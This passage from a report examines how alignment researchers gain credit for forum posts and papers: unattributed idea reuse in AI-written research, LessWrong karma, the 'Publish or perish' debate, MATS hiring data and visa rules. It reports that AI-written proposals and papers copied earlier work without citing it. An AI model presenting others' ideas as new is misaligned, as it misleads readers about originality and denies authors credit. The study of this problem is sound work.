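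### Ideas reused without credit in AI-written research

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 research documents written by AI. Thirty-six were new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other 14 were proposals and papers that earlier projects had presented as good examples. The experts scored each document for similarity to existing work. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers whose work had apparently been copied to check the score. After the replies, Gupta and Pruthi lowered the scores of a few documents.

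| Score | Meaning | Documents | Checked with source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Partial overlap | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Slight similarity | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

The checked documents that scored 4 or 5 make up 24 percent of all 50. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach every author, and including the unchecked documents with those scores raises the total to 36 percent. None of these documents credited its sources. The experts were told to look for copying, which probably helped them find cases that ordinary reviewers would miss. The rate covers only AI-written documents, so it does not show that people copy less. It is also unclear how much of the copying came from recall, because the system that wrote the new proposals began by retrieving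 related papers.

The documents with a score of 5 had all passed an automatic check against Semantic Scholar. Newer checks are much better. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model disguise 95 recent papers as 380 new proposals. Their checking system, which compares individual claims, caught 97 percent of the disguised papers and nearly always named the right source.

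They also removed the original papers from the collection that the system searched. The system was then supposed to accept the proposals as new, since nothing in the collection matched them. Likewise, if the collection contained only papers, even a perfect check would approve a proposal that copied a forum post.

The best evidence about more recent systems comes from mathematics, where people keep public lists of open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts results on Paul Erdős's problems using a register that volunteers maintain. By the end of June 2026, it listed 57 results that AI systems had reached with little human help and for which nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, people found such work only afterwards. A second way of counting gives 61 and 25, so by either count about three in ten of these results turned out to have a precedent. One problem had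 appeared in a 2012 contest to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). These figures don't show copying, because the result would look the same whether a model had worked out the proof again or partly recalled it.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician noted in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that closely related ideas in the literature "are not appropriately referenced" in the AI-written paper.

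Language models can also restore credit. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report using GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the main online list had not marked as solved.

### Likely effects on forum posts

None of these studies measured credit for alignment posts, so what follows is inference.

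AI search tools are probably making posts easier to find, because a user can describe an idea without knowing what it is called. The two people who missed the academic work on quining cooperation in 2012 could now search for it this way. An academic could also find a forum post with an unfamiliar title, but only if the tool searches the open web, and the academic would still have to cite it.

Models may also repeat ideas from their training text without naming a source. Suppose Farah asks a chatbot how to test whether another model cuts corners, and it suggests giving that model a false deadline. The chatbot's training text included Ana's comment and Ben's post, but the answer mentions neither. If Farah then asks for a reference, the chatbot may well name Chen's paper, because other papers cite it more often. Ana and Ben get no credit, even though Farah hasn't knowingly copied anyone.

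This would make priority disputes harder to settle. Even if Farah truthfully said she had never read the post, that would no longer show she had reached the idea independently. A complete record of her conversation would show that the chatbot suggested the test, but not whether the suggestion came from Ben's post. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a similar worry about private work, which, unlike a forum post, has no public date. The worry is that an AI system might pass one person's "half-finished work" to somebody else.

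The law is unlikely to help Ben. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) reviewed 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents, mainly from the European Union and the United States. None created a general duty to credit authors whose work developers use to train AI.

Before writing the paper, Farah can also ask a tool with web search who first proposed the test, tell it to include forums and blogs, and open the pages it finds to check what they say and when they appeared. If she finds Ben's post, she should cite it directly. If she finds nothing, she can write that a language model suggested the false deadline, so readers know there may be an earlier source.

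## How unequal credit shapes careers and the choice of where to publish

A good forum post can help someone get a job at an AI laboratory but do little to help them get a university post or a visa. Where researchers publish therefore depends partly on whom they need to impress next, and also on how much attention their work gets without promotion. In *On Being Visible as a Researcher (Some Lessons)*, Yong (2024), an early-career researcher, called it a privilege to be cited without going to great lengths to publicise one's work, and thought this privilege often came from a famous laboratory or a famous senior author.

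### What gatekeepers count

Few gatekeepers mention forum posts, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on their other criteria.

| Gatekeeper | Stated or usual criteria | Likely value of a forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral programmes | Grades, letters, research experience | Depends on who reads the application |
| Universities hiring staff | Prestigious publications, citations | Low |
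| AI laboratories | Research record, references, sometimes blog posts and code | Can be high |
| AI safety grant-makers | Seldom public | Can be high if they read the forums |
| MATS fellowship | Publications, blog posts, code, references | Can be high |
| US extraordinary ability category | Three of ten kinds of evidence | Uncertain |
| UK Global Talent visa | Research experience or leading publications, depending on the route | Low |

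Universities often base academic credit on prestigious publications, citations and journal impact factors, according to *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, 2025). A post missing from the databases adds nothing to any of these. Doctoral programmes seldom say how much a publication counts towards admission. A professor who reads LessWrong may be impressed by a post there, but applicants can't count on having such a professor on the admissions committee.

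Laboratories can be more flexible. On its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their resume. About half of the company's technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining. In an advertisement for interpretability researchers, Anthropic asks for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability.

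Personal knowledge of a candidate may matter more in hiring than public credit. In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's account, than from credentials, interviews or publications. Their organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they try hard to avoid hiring mistakes. They got little from ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students. MATS describes its report as a set of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supplies personal references of this kind.

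Alex Altair, who recently chose people for his research team Dovetail, gave a similar account in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He found it much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. A post or paper may therefore help a stranger most by getting a well-connected researcher to read their work and perhaps collaborate with them.

Much of the money for alignment research outside companies comes from a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism. Some presumably read the forums, but they seldom say how they weigh a post against a paper.

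### Visa rules

People of "extraordinary ability" can apply for permanent residence in the United States themselves, without a job offer, according to *Extraordinary Ability* (2025), part of the policy manual of the US immigration service (USCIS). This makes the category attractive to independent researchers. An applicant who has not won a major international award needs at least three of ten kinds of evidence. The regulation's list, reproduced in *From 8 CFR 204.5*, includes scholarly articles "in professional or major trade publications or other major media" and original contributions of major significance.

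Officials consider a publication's intended audience and circulation when they decide whether an article counts, as Inside Business Immigration's *USCIS Provides New Guidance for EB-1 Eligibility Criteria* explains. Locke Immigration's *EB-1A Criterion*, a law firm's guide, lists peer-reviewed journal articles as qualifying and discusses preprints among the issues on which officials ask for more evidence. But officials can't add requirements that aren't in the regulation. USCIS issued guidance in 2010 after a court found that the agency had done so for the articles criterion.

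A forum post may therefore not qualify as a scholarly article but still help show a major contribution, because citations by peers are evidence of one. The logit lens post would be a plausible example, although nostalgebraist would have to prove to an official that they wrote it.

The UK's Global Talent visa has a route involving peer review of the application, which is open to active researchers with a PhD or equivalent research experience, according to *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*. On the technology route, people can apply on the strength of an academic contribution. They usually need top-tier publications, presentations or awards, and a trade publication may not be enough, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *The UK’s Global Talent route for tech experts*. A forum post would presumably count for less than a trade publication.

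### Whether a publication record predicts good work

MATS is unusual in having data on this. It accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants and tells them that publications, blog posts, open-source projects and other substantial research can all help. It also says that its ideal applicant for technical work has research experience, generally at postgraduate level.

An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026) recommends that reviewers keep scoring applicants' publication records, calling this the most consistent signal across cohorts. But reviewers had given such a score in only two of the three cohorts for which the analysis compared applications with mentors' later ratings. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, no feature strongly predicted the ratings in all three cohorts. All the features together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings,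 so applications did not show most of what made a fellow successful.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that the publication score was better at predicting whether fellows would publish after the programme. This is unsurprising, since people who have published before know how to do it again. The result does not show that they do better research than people who have written only posts. The analysis also covers only people who were admitted, so it can't show how rejected forum authors would have done.

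At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60 percent of fellows told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment.

### Karma, links and the LessWrong Review

The forums have their own measures of credit. Readers' votes determine a post's karma and add to its author's total, and votes from users with more karma can count for more. The software also lists the posts that link to a given post, which works a little like a citation count. The site counted 158 incoming links for one leading post and just over 60 for the logit lens post.

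Karma mostly reflects what readers thought of a post in its first few days. The yearly LessWrong Review takes place later. Each December, users vote to nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and then vote again. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) reported 339 nominations for 2022 posts, up from 291 for 2021 posts. At the time, janus's "Simulators" was third in the nomination vote, behind two essays by Yudkowsky.

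The first LessWrong review hid authors' names from voters and put the posts in random order. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, Raemon (2024) wrote that later reviews had mostly stopped doing this, and wondered whether to hide the names again. Visible names probably help well-known authors, much as Merton described for eminent scientists. The 2023 review also let users import papers from arXiv as PDFs and nominate them.

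The review does not replace refereeing. When the site's users tried to organise proper reviews of alignment work, a commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* doubted that it would help. The commenter thought reviewers would have to be better than the authors at spotting confused arguments, and expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing.

This kind of standing is useful among people who read the forums, but it helps less elsewhere. Someone who has never used LessWrong can't tell whether 200 karma is a lot. A short announcement can earn more karma than a proof that few readers can follow, and links from other posts don't appear in citation databases. Some academics also distrust the site. Transformer reported that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that some claims endorsed there lead established researchers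 to see its users as overconfident beginners. An applicant can partly get around these problems by describing what came of the post instead of its score, for example with a statement any committee can understand, such as "Four papers use this method."

### The "Publish or perish" debate

Krueger's 2023 forum post *Publish or perish* started the fullest argument about these incentives. He described telling alignment researchers outside universities and large companies to write up their work for machine learning conferences. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should make funding conditional on producing work that outsiders can evaluate.

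Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who do not publish have a "moat", because newcomers must come to them to learn about the topic and nobody more skilled arrives to outdo them. Commenters found this hard to believe, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post. One of them added that publishing only on LessWrong is a strange way to pursue one's own interests, because it brings fewer citations and risks having one's ideas stolen. The same commenter thought it more likely that people exaggerate the effort papers take because writing them is boring. Krueger answered that people were in fact shielding themselves from competition, though he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly.

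Steven Byrnes, whose series on brain-like AI had been rejected by arXiv, disagreed that almost everyone was making the same mistake. He argued that getting a paper into a conference takes time that could go into research, so the right choice depends on the person and the project. He also rejected the assumption that academics don't read blog posts. Many machine learning papers come with one because it is easier to read than the paper.

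David Manheim, who had helped turn two forum posts into papers, disagreed with this calculation and argued that people who want AI to be safe should ask what helps the field. Publication is a public good, he said, and most of its benefits go to people other than the author. If researchers consider only what they personally gain and lose, they will publish too little even when each of them reasons correctly.

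Byrnes replied that the incentives push the other way, because grants, jobs and status come from work that looks impressive, which is not always the work that makes progress. Academics complain about colleagues who exaggerate their originality, chase fashionable topics and split results into too many papers. He agreed that somebody should explain alignment to the wider machine learning community, but thought that university researchers such as Krueger were already doing so and would continue. For some projects, he said, aiming at a conference would halve the useful research, or worse if it changed what people chose to work on. He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who need to spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon.

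Manheim accepted that chasing publications can be wasteful, but thought that forum authors did not even write clearly enough for one another. If they did, turning a post into a paper would take much less work. He also warned that people can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that the work was incomplete or already known. The rediscovery of program equilibrium is a good example of this. He recommended arXiv as a first step, since it brings many of the benefits without the effort of review.

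Byrnes offered his own career as a counterexample. After two years of full-time alignment work, he had no peer-reviewed papers on it and no immediate plans for any. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time writing neuroscience papers. Some authors had told him he might be the first person, apart from referees and close collaborators, to read their paper in detail. Manheim answered that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD. People early in their careers have trouble being taken seriously without a record that others can check.

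Manheim seems right about beginners. Byrnes succeeded by approaching experts directly, which is harder for someone they have no reason to answer. Neither man had data on the public benefit. Byrnes's research also helps other people, and whether the field gains more from another hundred hours of it or from a paper about the last project must depend on the project, so Krueger's proposal seems too blunt. A funder could instead offer to pay for the writing and let the researcher decide whether to do it.

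### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that Dev and Ben Ortiz, from the invented chatbot example, have each just published a forum post. Dev is applying to doctoral programmes, and Ben has a two-year grant from a funder who reads the forums. Each could spend another 100 hours, about as long as the Goodhart paper took, turning the post into a paper.

*gain from paper = chance of acceptance × extra reward − hours × value of an hour*

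The extra reward is the career benefit that an accepted paper adds to what the post has already brought its author. The value of an hour is what the author could gain by spending it on something else. All values are illustrative, and one point is what an hour of ordinary study is worth to Dev.

| | Dev, doctoral applicant | Ben, funded independent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hours | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 60% |
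| Extra reward | 300 | 80 |
| Value of an hour | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gain from paper | 180 − 100 = +80 | 48 − 150 = −102 |

Dev should write the paper and Ben should not. Both decisions would reverse if Dev's extra reward were 80 and Ben's 300, with everything else the same. Dev would then lose 52 points by writing the paper, and Ben would gain 30. Swapping the values of their time instead would change neither decision. So Ben should reconsider if his grant is ending and he needs a visa, and Dev can skip the paper if the professor he hopes to work with has read his post and wants nothing more.

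Ben's decision also changes if the paper takes less than 32 hours. That may be realistic now that a language model can do much of the formatting, but arXiv has refused hastily converted posts, so saving time could lower the chance of acceptance. For Dev, the paper would be worth up to 180 hours of work, provided it is out before his applications are due.

Manheim would say that these figures leave out everyone else. If an accepted paper by Ben were also worth 200 points to other researchers, the total gain would be:

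*0.6 × (80 + 200) − 100 × 1.5 = +18*

A funder might then sensibly pay Ben to write it. Byrnes would reply that Ben's next project would help other people too. If each hour of it were worth one more point to them, the total would be:

*0.6 × (80 + 200) − 100 × 2.5 = −82*

The two men could agree on the formula and still disagree about what to do, because nobody has measured either of the added values.

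### Careers that began with informal work

Hoagy Cunningham was first author of the independent September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders that followed Sharkey's forum report. By May 2024 he was at Anthropic and had co-written *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of the same method. The earlier work very plausibly helped him get the job, though the dates alone can't prove it. He had also put that work on arXiv as a full paper with experiments, so his case does not show that a forum post would have been enough.

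Several forum authors have gone on to help choose who enters the field. Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Alex Turner and Vanessa Kosoy were mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme at MATS, where mentors had a large say in which applicants got in. But Nanda had worked at Anthropic before he published his grokking post, so posting did not start his career. Byrnes is a clearer example of someone who built an alignment career mainly on posts, though he already had a PhD.

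People who got jobs after writing forum posts are easier to find than those who didn't. Someone who wrote ten good posts, got no job and went back to programming rarely announces it. Even if most of a laboratory's hires had written forum posts, most people who write them might not get hired. Suppose 30 of the 40 people a laboratory hired had written posts. If 1,000 people with similar posts, including those 30, had wanted the jobs, only 3 percent of them got one.

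Survey figures have a similar problem. In 2024, 72 former fellows, 46 percent of those asked, answered a MATS survey. Of these, 68 percent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. About 39 had got past the first round for a job, and 64 percent of those who gave details had accepted an offer, which is at most about 25 of the 72. Some of the others were students who were not looking for work, and roughly 85 former fellows did not answer, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. A later MATS survey had 123 respondents, and its analysts warned that it was heavily skewed towards successful alumni.

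Other programmes report less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a forum post, criticises a claim by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. According to the post, BlueDot does not define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

Luck also plays a large part. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports that its author applied to nine research groups in the programme and got into one, after rejections from the other eight and from two other fellowships. The applicant had three mathematics and planning papers, one of them only on arXiv. If the ninth group had also rejected them, the same record would look like evidence that papers don't help.

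### Side effects of rewarding papers or speed

When gatekeepers reward papers, researchers have a reason to keep an idea private until the paper is ready. Dev may decide not to mention his test on a forum in October if a larger group could finish the experiments before he applies in December. His caution is reasonable, but it means other people can't build on the idea or tell him what is wrong with it. Topics with quick, measurable results are also easier to turn into papers, so a student may avoid the conceptual questions that the forums were meant for.

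Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered a very long time in AI. Posting quickly makes sense if the result will soon be out of date. But rewarding speed encourages people to announce results before they have checked them, as well as to race to post fragments, which Hendrycks warned about. Readers will probably forget a bold early claim if it turns out to be wrong, but its author can point to the date if it turns out to be right.

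Company secrecy can stop work before it begins. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that papers and blog posts went through a large internal review that focused more on how they would look than on whether they were right. Staff who expected a refusal wondered, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" Researchers get no credit outside the company for unpublished results, so those who may want to change jobs have a further reason to choose safer topics.

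Replication earns little credit under either system. A paper that confirms someone else's result is hard to present as new, and a post that confirms one is unlikely to attract many votes. One former MATS fellow told MATS that they planned to choose projects that built on other people's work, because they did not want to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion". In its advertisement for interpretability researchers, Anthropic asks for people who like writing up their results "even when they're null", but researchers still need somewhere to publish such results and a reason to spend months on them.

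References could reward some of this work. In its 2025 interviews, MATS heard that employers would value a structured evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. A mentor could use the evaluation to record that a fellow had found a serious mistake in a published result, even if the correction never became a paper. This would help only people who have a mentor. An independent researcher who found the same mistake would still have to publish the correction and hope somebody notices.
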